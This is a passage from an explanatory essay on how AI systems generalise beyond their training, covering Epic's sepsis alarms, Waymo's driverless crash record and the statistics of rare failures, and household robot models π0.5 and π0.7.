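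### Shortcuts and underspecification

The alarm's use of doctors' orders is an example of what Geirhos and colleagues in 2020 called shortcut learning. An antibiotics order is a more reliable clue across hospitals than the metal token in their pneumonia X-rays, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. A developer could therefore test the alarm on randomly held-out records, or even on held-out hospitals, and still get good results. Kamran and colleagues exposed the problem by discarding the alarm's later scores.

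*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) described a wider problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce several models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The pictures of stars and moons, which fitted several rules equally well, are a simple case. In one of the paper's own cases, the researchers trained many versions of a network that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, with small differences such as the random numbers used to start training. The versions had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out records, but differed more when the researchers altered the times in the records and removed some of the laboratory tests. Some versions evidently relied more than others on hospital routine, and the developer could not find out which from the ordinary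 test.

Later work found that a shortcut is sometimes easier to remove than these results suggested. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studied image networks that relied on backgrounds, for instance to tell water birds from land birds. The networks had also learned what the birds looked like, but gave that too little weight. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of pictures in which the background did not predict the type of bird, corrected most of this reliance on backgrounds.

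Developers can also design a system to avoid shortcuts from the start. *Development and validation of SXI++ large numerical model (LNM) algorithm* describes COMPOSER, another sepsis alarm, which gives older measurements less weight so that its predictions can't rely on how often staff take them. COMPOSER also withholds a prediction when a patient's data look unlike its training data, a safeguard MYCIN lacked when its users entered a patient with cholera.

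### The revised model

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that Epic had also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

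*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had followed that advice. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
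|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and the second scored higher everywhere. The second version also performed well on the test that the first had failed, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

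The alerts remained mostly false, though, and a threshold that suited one health system would not suit another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The results may somewhat overstate the alarm's performance, because it was in use during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis.

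In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. Patel and colleagues pooled the studies of the first version and got an AUC of 0.65. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that this research mostly concerned its older models, and that the call for local validation and customisation matched its own guidance.

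Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local training at three hospitals around Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 when each patient was judged by their highest score, well within the range of the locally trained models. This method uses the whole stay for patients without sepsis, but only the last eight hours before onset for those with it, so it ignores their earlier false alerts. When the researchers instead tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce the burden on staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53, possibly because an early false alert suppressed a later correct one.

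### Whether local training is adaptation or special-casing

Dutta and colleagues trained the second version on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. A year later, in a silent trial whose scores staff could not see, its AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.84. The version without local training had an AUC of 0.62 at the Boston-area hospitals, but the two studies differed in their patients, their methods and how they applied the definition of sepsis. Measuring how much local training adds would require testing both versions on the same patients.

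Local training can teach a model how sepsis appears in a new group of patients, which is adaptation. The same training run can also teach it habits peculiar to that hospital, such as which doctors order which tests, which is special-casing. A developer can distinguish the two by testing the retrained model at another hospital, or after the first hospital changes its procedures. The Mass General Brigham model showed no decline in performance over nearly six months, but the researchers report no such change in procedures, so this is weak evidence against special-casing.

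A hospital may not care whether its alarm generalises, because it needs the alarm to work only on its own patients. Retraining can be worthwhile for the same reason that R1's customer rules were. But the hospital then has to check the model whenever its laboratory, staff or patients change, and it needs enough cases to train the model on. The critical access hospitals in the Massachusetts study, which are small and mostly rural, together had 102 cases in nearly six months. A hospital of that size would have to use data from other hospitals, so it would depend on the model generalising from their patients to its own.

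One large health system used 250,000 visits, but nobody in these studies measured how few would have been enough. A model that needed that many would be slow to adapt by the definition of adaptability used here.

### When accuracy carries over

Good results in the original setting are often a useful guide to results elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested a wide range of image classifiers on familiar data and on data from changed conditions, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on rescaled axes, the points fell close to a straight line in most cases, so models that did better on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data. One exception was a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, where models with similar accuracy on familiar slides could differ widely on slides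 from a new hospital. Teney and colleagues (2022) found real data sets on which models that did better in familiar conditions did worse in new ones, and argued that earlier studies had missed such cases by testing too narrow a selection of models.

The second sepsis model mostly fits the optimistic pattern. Epic's own tests gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, close to what Wong and colleagues later found. But a straight-line relationship between accuracy in the original and new settings mainly helps a buyer choose between models. Every model on the line can lose accuracy in the new setting, and the best may still not be good enough to use.

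Even the first version helped patients in a randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department, where the alarm alerted both doctors and pharmacists. Patients whose doctors had access to the warnings received antibiotics sooner and, on average, spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. Most of the validation studies measured only how well the scores predicted sepsis, so they can't rule out similar benefits elsewhere. But the trial doesn't show that the alarm would help on a cancer ward, or in a hospital where nobody has time to respond to it.

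## Driverless taxis and the evidence needed for rare failures

Around 2014, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in a car from Google's self-driving project. The drive was essentially perfect, and he thought the technology was close to ready. The project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that self-driving was still nowhere near done.

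A large hospital sees enough sepsis cases in a few months to measure how often its sepsis alarm is wrong. Fatal crashes are far rarer, at about one death for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, but a single serious crash can end a company's programme. Uber stopped developing driverless cars after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, owned by General Motors, closed its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

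### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. In his view, "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that his team at Tesla added two or three nines in five years.

The number of nines in a reliability figure depends on the unit. American drivers cover 99.9999989% of miles without a death, which is almost eight nines. Measured per 10,000 miles, roughly a year's driving, the same record has fewer than four nines.

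Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work assumes that fixes generalise. If every round of engineering halves the remaining failures, whatever their cause, each nine takes about 3.3 rounds. Better detection of pedestrians might work like this, because it helps on every street. But suppose engineers fix one type of failure at a time, starting with the most common, and the frequency of each type falls as 1/rank². Ten fixes then leave 6% of the failures and a hundred leave 0.6%, so each nine takes about ten times as many fixes as the last.

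Rarer failures take more driving to find. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 miles will appear about ten times in 10,000 miles, while a fault that occurs once in a million miles needs 10 million miles to appear as often. Waymo has met this need by expanding. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that the company's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, said in a 2025 interview that something a driver might experience once in a lifetime happens to the fleet every week or every month.

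### What failure-free miles can prove

Suppose a car has the same probability p of failing in each mile, independently of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

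p ≈ 3/n

If a car drives n miles without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about three failures per n miles. If Karpathy's ride had covered ten miles, the exact bound would have been a 26% chance of failure per mile, so a ride without failures could not have ruled out a car that fails about once every four miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to estimate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate precisely, or showing a modest improvement on human drivers,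 would require even more miles.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

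The distance in the last row is in the billions of miles because the improvement is small. For a car 80% safer than human drivers, the same formula gives only 177 million miles. That can't be right, because even a car that never killed anybody would need 275 million. The formula relies on the normal curve, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out is inaccurate when crashes are few. An exact calculation for small counts shows that a single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million, and a second raises it to 578 million. Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. By its figures, this would add about 9% to the distance.

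The 3/n formula assumes that all n miles are trials of one system under one mix of conditions. But a software update creates a different system, so strictly speaking the count restarts from zero. Waymo's fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week in early 2026, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. At that rate it would take 69 weeks to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would have changed the software in the meantime. Engineers can argue that an update leaves most of the driving unchanged, but they need evidence from other tests, such as running the old and new versions through the same simulated situations.

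A new city has a different mix of driving conditions, and a large total mileage can include little evidence about any one of them. If a road layout accounts for one mile in 10,000, then 271 million miles of driving include only about 27,000 miles of it. Even if the cars had no failures on those miles, the upper bound on their failure rate there would be one per 9,000 miles. If another city has a lot of that layout, the overall record is weak evidence of how the cars will perform there.

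Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove a driverless car is safe before release through test driving alone. They recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios, pilot services, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. Waymo does much of this. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This kind of test provides evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for deaths to occur, but it covers only crashes that human drivers get into, and driverless cars may crash in new ways.

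### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The last figure means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The counts of serious crashes below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

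| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Reduction in crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 10 | 1 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 | 87% |

The zero counts of serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. In Los Angeles, the 3/n rule bounds the serious-crash rate at 0.045 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.15, so Waymo's rate is at least 70% lower. Austin is borderline, with a bound of 0.14 and a human rate of 0.17. The stricter two-sided interval that Waymo uses would raise the bound to 0.175. In Atlanta, the bound is 0.35, well above the human rate of 0.22, and average human drivers would have had a 15% chance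 of no serious crashes over the same distance. Across all five areas, three serious crashes in 271 million miles are enough to show a reduction of at least 86%.

These comparisons depend on the human benchmark. Waymo starts from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers puts two vehicles in the human statistics. Waymo researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles.

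Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate it compares itself with to compensate. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human rate also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than a rate for sober drivers in new cars. A 25-million-mile insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with people driving recent models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than they did, and 92% fewer than human drivers overall. No comparable benchmark exists for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

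Teoh and colleagues independently compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as scraping the underside of a car on a driveway. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'.

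IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco reduction is far below Waymo's 90%, but it includes crashes that only damaged property. The study also compares Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, without giving extra weight to busier districts, which probably made the human drivers look better. It relies on judgement in classifying crashes and on Waymo's own mileage figures, but it supports the conclusion that the cars crash less.

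Over the period IIHS studied, Waymo drove about 0.02% as many miles as people did in the same areas. Even if its cars had never crashed, the effect would have been too small to see in citywide totals. This weakens the objection in Streetsblog NYC (2026) that streets haven't become safer where Waymo operates, although traffic injuries in San Francisco did go from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27.

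A better objection is that the cars often drive empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. If half of all miles were empty, an 82% reduction per mile driven would become a 64% reduction per mile with a passenger. That is still a large improvement on people driving themselves, and human taxi drivers also cover empty miles.

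Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths, so it doesn't publish a separate comparison for them. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents, lists a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal one involving a driverless car with nobody aboard. Boing Boing (2025) reported that in September a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and another car then struck and killed the rider. With two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice RAND's figure for human drivers. The figures aren't fully comparable, because RAND counted each death once however many vehicles were in the crash. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but the mileage alone doesn't prove it.

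### Boundaries, maps and remote helpers

Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they do all the driving without supervision, but only under set conditions. These conditions, such as particular areas and weather, are called the operational design domain. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can, but none exists yet.

The boundary itself is not special-casing, because it removes cases, as a factory fence does for a welding robot, and doesn't help the car get the remaining ones right. The detailed maps that Waymo makes of its streets before offering rides are special-casing by the definition used here, since a map of Phoenix is no help in Dallas. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the driving depends on these maps. A car that uses the map only to check what its sensors detect can cope when roadworks move a lane, but a car that relies on the map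 may follow a lane that no longer exists. Evaluators could measure this dependence by giving the car an outdated map in simulation and counting the additional errors.

In an ambiguous situation, a Waymo car can request help from a remote worker, who might indicate which lane to take or draw a path for it. Karpathy said that with such arrangements "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight, but added that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. Waymo replies that the workers supply information while the car keeps driving itself, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice. Either way, Waymo's crash rates reflect the combined performance of the cars and the remote workers.

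Remote help lets a company release a driving system that handles most situations but not yet all of them. It saves labour only if requests are rare. Suppose each car asks for one minute of help every 100 miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is one minute every four hours, so one worker could in theory serve 240 cars. But this average doesn't account for requests that arrive together. If a power cut put out the traffic lights and all 240 cars asked at once, the last would wait almost four hours.

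Help also depends on the car detecting that it needs it. If the car asks for help and gets no answer, it can stop somewhere safe. This fallback is about as general as a response can be, because the car only has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, not understand it. Stopping has its own risks, and Waymo's figures include crashes in which somebody hits a stationary Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often. Crash rates also leave out cases where a stopped car blocks a fire engine without touching it.

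### Entering new cities

Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It has since expanded much faster. In July 2026, anyone with the app could ride in more than ten cities, and Waymo was about to start driverless trips for employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In August it opened to everyone in Dallas and Houston, where it had carried some members of the public since February. By then nearly 150,000 people had ridden in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston. Waymo also plans services in London, Munich and Singapore.

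Waymo's cars have shown no sign so far of driving worse in the newer cities. Their injury-crash rate was 0.52 per million miles in Austin and 0.81 in Atlanta, compared with 0.56 to 0.86 in the three older markets. If the software had learned only the streets of Phoenix and San Francisco, the rates in Austin and Atlanta should be much higher.

This is good evidence of generalisation, but weaker evidence of adaptability. Waymo announces opening dates and rider numbers, but not the mapping hours, test miles or engineering changes behind each launch. Two companies could open ten cities a year with the same crash rates, one by sending a few cars to check the maps and the other by sending a hundred engineers, and only the first could expand cheaply. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo's service was not yet economical. The company has since grown, to about 51,000 rides a day in California in September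 2026, but ride numbers don't measure the cost per ride.

The next cities will also be a harder test. They include Denver, which gets plenty of snow. Waymo says that none of the places in its safety data gets appreciable snow, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in it. The data also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison.

### School buses and closed ramps

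American drivers must stop when a school bus stops to let children on or off. Humanoid Liability reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its robotaxis had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. These violations may not appear in crash rates, because a car that illegally passes a school bus usually doesn't hit anyone.

An error that is rare for one car can be frequent across a fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles and handles 2% of those encounters wrongly. Each car then makes one such error every 250,000 miles, which is many years of ordinary driving, but a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week makes 16 errors a week. The car's software may also assign high confidence to its wrong decisions, in which case neither the remote workers nor the fallback stop can help.

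Having a large fleet helps the company test a fix sooner. By the 3/n rule, 300 correct encounters in a row would show with 95% confidence that the error rate had fallen below 1%. The imaginary fleet meets 800 stopped buses a week, so it could collect that evidence in under three days. Showing that the error no longer leads to injuries would take far longer.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The fleet had numbered about 3,000 earlier in the year, so the recall probably covered all or nearly all of it. Because the cars run copies of the same program, they share the same mistakes, unlike human drivers. A single change in the world or a single bad update can affect every car at once, so the miles in the 3/n formula are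 less independent than they look.

Special-casing is a reasonable remedy for stopped school buses. They look much alike and the law about them changes little within a state, so a rule written specially for them could last for years. Ramp closures need a driving system that generalises, because they move from night to night and contractors mark them in different ways. Waymo could add each known closure to its maps, but the cars would still need to recognise an unannounced one from its cones and barriers.

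### Tesla's approach

Tesla relies mainly on cameras and trains its software on driving by customers' cars in many countries, instead of using a larger set of sensors and mapping one city at a time. Karpathy considers this the more scalable strategy, though he led it for five years. If it works, expanding to a new city should cost Tesla very little. The company has sold driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving for years and began a small robotaxi service in 2025.

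The customer version requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. It can therefore be useful at a success rate far too low for unattended work, like the office model whose results an employee checks. But IIHS warns that supervising such systems is monotonous, that drivers' attention fades, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

Supervised miles are also weaker evidence than driverless ones. Suppose drivers prevent 99% of the crashes the software would cause, and the cars go 100 million miles without a crash. The 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the supervised crash rate at 3 per 100 million miles. Without supervision, the bound would be a hundred times higher, or one crash in about 330,000 miles. Tesla can learn more by working out what the car would have done at each takeover, as Kalra and Paddock describe other developers doing. But outsiders can't check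 those judgements without the recordings.

US regulators require companies operating driverless cars to report crashes but not miles. In July 2026 IIHS noted that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not. Without Tesla's mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether ten robotaxi crashes would be a good record or a bad one.

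## Household robots in homes they were not trained in

Homes have much less in common with one another than roads do. A driverless car in a new city still finds lane markings, traffic lights and drivers who mostly follow familiar rules. In a new home, a robot may find the cutlery in a drawer, a jar or the dishwasher, and the drawer may have a handle, a knob or only a groove under its edge. A household robot has to cope with whatever its customer owns, whereas most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses, where the owner decides what they will encounter.

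### What a robot video leaves out

A video of a robot clearing a table shows that it cleared that table once. Viewers can't tell how many attempts failed, whether a person was controlling the arms remotely, or where the training data came from. Robots mostly learn by imitation. People perform a task by operating the robot remotely, a computer records the camera images and movements, and a network learns to produce similar movements from similar images. If the recordings come from the room in the video, the network may rely on where the table stands, much as Geirhos and colleagues' network relied on where the stars and moons appeared, and the robot could fail if someone moves the table.

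The US start-up Physical Intelligence announced a model for household robots in *π0.5* (2025). According to the paper, impressive robot demonstrations typically work in one specific environment, often with data from the test scene or a very similar one. The company included its own earlier model in this criticism.

### What can differ from training

*X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots, separates five things that can differ from the training data: the objects, the surroundings, the wording of the instruction, the way the task is set up and the robot's body. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) adds the camera's position, the starting positions of the robot and the objects, and the height of the table. Lighting also matters. (A generalist policy is a single learned program that turns images and instructions into movements for many tasks.)

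Testing every combination is impractical. Five factors with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations, which would keep one robot busy day and night for about seven months at three minutes a trial. The factor-based evaluation therefore used a statistical model to choose the most informative trials for finding where a policy fails. The researchers checked this method against more than 700 real trials for each of three tasks. They judged that generalist policies still struggle in ordinary surroundings.

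### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

π0.5 takes camera images and a written instruction such as "clean the bedroom". It first produces a short text naming the next step, such as "pick up the pillow", and then generates one second of movement for the arms and wheels. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained it on about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. These recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other sources, including laboratory robots, robot arms fixed in place in many more homes, and captioned pictures from the web.

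The researchers tested the model in three real homes and in mock kitchens and bedrooms, none of which were in the training data. In the real homes, the robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report that the robots consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks in each home. The training data included all these chores, so the test varied the rooms and objects but not the type of work.

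The scoring gave credit for partial success. For the drawer task, a robot earned one point each for picking up the object, opening the drawer, putting the object in and closing the drawer. A robot that always did everything except close the drawer would score 75% without ever finishing the task. The researchers also removed trials cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes. That is reasonable when comparing models, but it means the scores exclude breakdowns that would affect a customer.

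A separate test measured whether the robot could move the right object. The researchers put five objects on a kitchen counter and told the robot to put one in a drawer or sink. They placed that object farthest away, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly at most about 20% of the time. They also trained versions of the model without some of the data, and Physical Intelligence published these success rates.

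| Training data | Familiar types of object | New types of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The model can't really be better with new types of object than with familiar ones. The columns aren't directly comparable, because the two tests used different objects and the one with new types used only the drawer. Comparisons within each column are fair. Removing the web data made almost no difference with familiar types of object but lowered the result by 20 percentage points with new ones. A developer who tested only familiar types would have concluded that the web data was useless, which is why each kind of change needs its own test.

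A robot that succeeds with each object 83% of the time, independently of the others, would finish putting away four items only 47% of the time. Black and colleagues list some of the causes of failure. The robot failed with unfamiliar drawer handles, its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes needlessly opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

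### How many homes are enough

Black and colleagues also measured how the number of training homes affects performance. They trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They used the same number of distinct examples for each version, so training on more locations added variety but no more data. Average performance in the mock rooms generally rose with the number of locations.

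The researchers also trained a control version on data from the test rooms. The version trained on data from 104 other locations did about as well, so special-casing the test rooms gained little once the training data covered enough other homes. Two further versions were trained without the data from other robots and the web, and both did much worse, even the one trained on data from the test rooms.

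The standard tests used only 40 trials per model, too few to establish a close match between the 104-home model and the control. If each trial were scored as a pass or a fail and both models passed about 80% of the time, a difference of less than about 18 percentage points could be due to chance. Partial credit makes the scores somewhat more precise, but the tests could still have missed a modest advantage for the control.

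If the result holds up, it could make household robots much cheaper. The training data contained about four hours of recordings per home. Collecting as much from each of a million customers would take about 4 million hours, whereas the 400 hours from the first hundred homes could serve them all.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), an earlier study, found a similar pattern with simpler tasks, such as pouring water and positioning a computer mouse. The researchers collected 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments. Performance in new environments followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of training environments removed about the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. When there were only a few environments or objects, adding objects helped more than adding environments.

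When a robot's failure rate follows a power law in the number of training homes, each successive improvement requires more additional homes than the last. Suppose a robot trained in 100 homes fails 20% of the time, and each doubling of the number of homes removes a fifth of the failures. Getting down to 2% would take a little over ten doublings, or about 128,000 homes. Developers who want reliable robots will probably also need another way to improve them, such as letting the robots learn from their own mistakes.

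### π0.7 and the specialists

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe how it was trained on recordings of very uneven quality, including failures. A network that imitates good and bad attempts alike tends to produce a mixture of the two. The researchers therefore labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. Some examples also included a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. In use, the operator asks for quality 5 and no mistakes, and a second model can generate the pictures.

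The researchers tested the descriptions on folding T-shirts and shorts. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. With descriptions, performance kept improving as they added worse recordings, whereas it could decline without descriptions.

They then compared π0.7 with specialists, which are models trained further on a single task. π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates at folding laundry, making espresso and building cardboard boxes, and it was faster at building boxes and folding the hardest laundry items. But π0.7 had learned partly from recordings of the specialists at work. When the researchers trained it without any recordings of robots working by themselves, it performed worse on all of these tasks, especially in speed. The owner of such a robot needs only one model, but for these tasks the developer still had to train the specialists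 first.

π0.7 also did better than earlier models when an instruction went against its training data. In the recordings, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked for the reverse. This is a good test for a shortcut, because a robot that has merely learned what usually happens in that scene will do the usual thing whatever the instruction. The earlier models struggled with it, while π0.7 could usually be steered to do the opposite of what it had seen.

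### Folding shirts with a different robot

Most of the folding data came from a small two-armed robot. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on shirt folding with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. The training data included other tasks on the UR5e but no folding. Using the generated pictures, π0.7 folded shirts successfully in 80% of trials. It gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the small robot usually approached it at an angle.

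For comparison, the researchers asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold shirts with the UR5e by remote control. The operators had folded shirts with the small robot but never with the UR5e, and they got no practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and on average completed 90.9% of the steps, while π0.7 completed 85.6%. The paper reports 30 attempts, but no number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so the count was probably slightly different. With about 30 attempts, the operators' true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 61% to 92%, so the two results are similar but can't be shown to be equal. The operators would presumably have improved with a few more tries, and the study did not measure how quickly π0.7 would.

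Overall, Ai and colleagues report that robots often succeed more than 90% of the time on tasks in the training data, and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. By the break-even formula used earlier for office software, a robot that succeeds 60% of the time is worth running unattended only if the harm from a failure is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a success. The limit rises to 4 times at 80% and 9 times at 90%. A badly folded shirt is well within those limits, but a broken dish or a flooded kitchen may not be.

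### The air fryer

In the best-known test of π0.7, a robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations. The company's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when the robot received only the overall instruction, it did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish.

The robot did much better when a person coached it one step at a time. Ai and colleagues list five commands, which told the robot to take hold of the handle with its left hand, open the fryer, lift the sweet potato with its right hand, place it inside and shut the fryer. They scored the task out of four, with one point for each step after the first. Earlier models did very poorly even with coaching, because they couldn't follow the commands.

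In the coached trials, a person supplied the plan and the robot carried it out. The researchers then used the commands from several coaching sessions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step. After that, the robot did about as well without a coach as it had with one. Adding a special case this way takes little effort, since somebody only has to talk the robot through the task a few times, without operating its arms.

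In the BusinessGhana article *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, one of the researchers recalls an early air-fryer experiment whose success rate rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour of improving the wording of the instructions. The paper does not report these figures. If they are right, the robot was very sensitive to wording, and the 95% was achieved with instructions tuned on the test task. A fair test would settle the wording first, then try it on an appliance that nobody had used to improve it.

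### Whether the robot had seen it before

When Physical Intelligence searched its training data for the source of the skill, it found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some footage from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company described these as quite different from what its robot did. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the DROID footage shows an arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. The robot's task was mostly the same, but with a sweet potato instead of a bottle.

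The company reasonably replies that the DROID arm is a different robot in a different room, and that a model that can transfer the arm's movements to a two-armed robot on wheels has generalised to some extent. The researchers also kept recordings from the generalisation tests out of the training data. They concede that they have too much data to say definitively which tasks are new, but argue that this kind of generalisation essentially means recombining familiar skills, and that the practical consequences are much the same whether or not a task is new.

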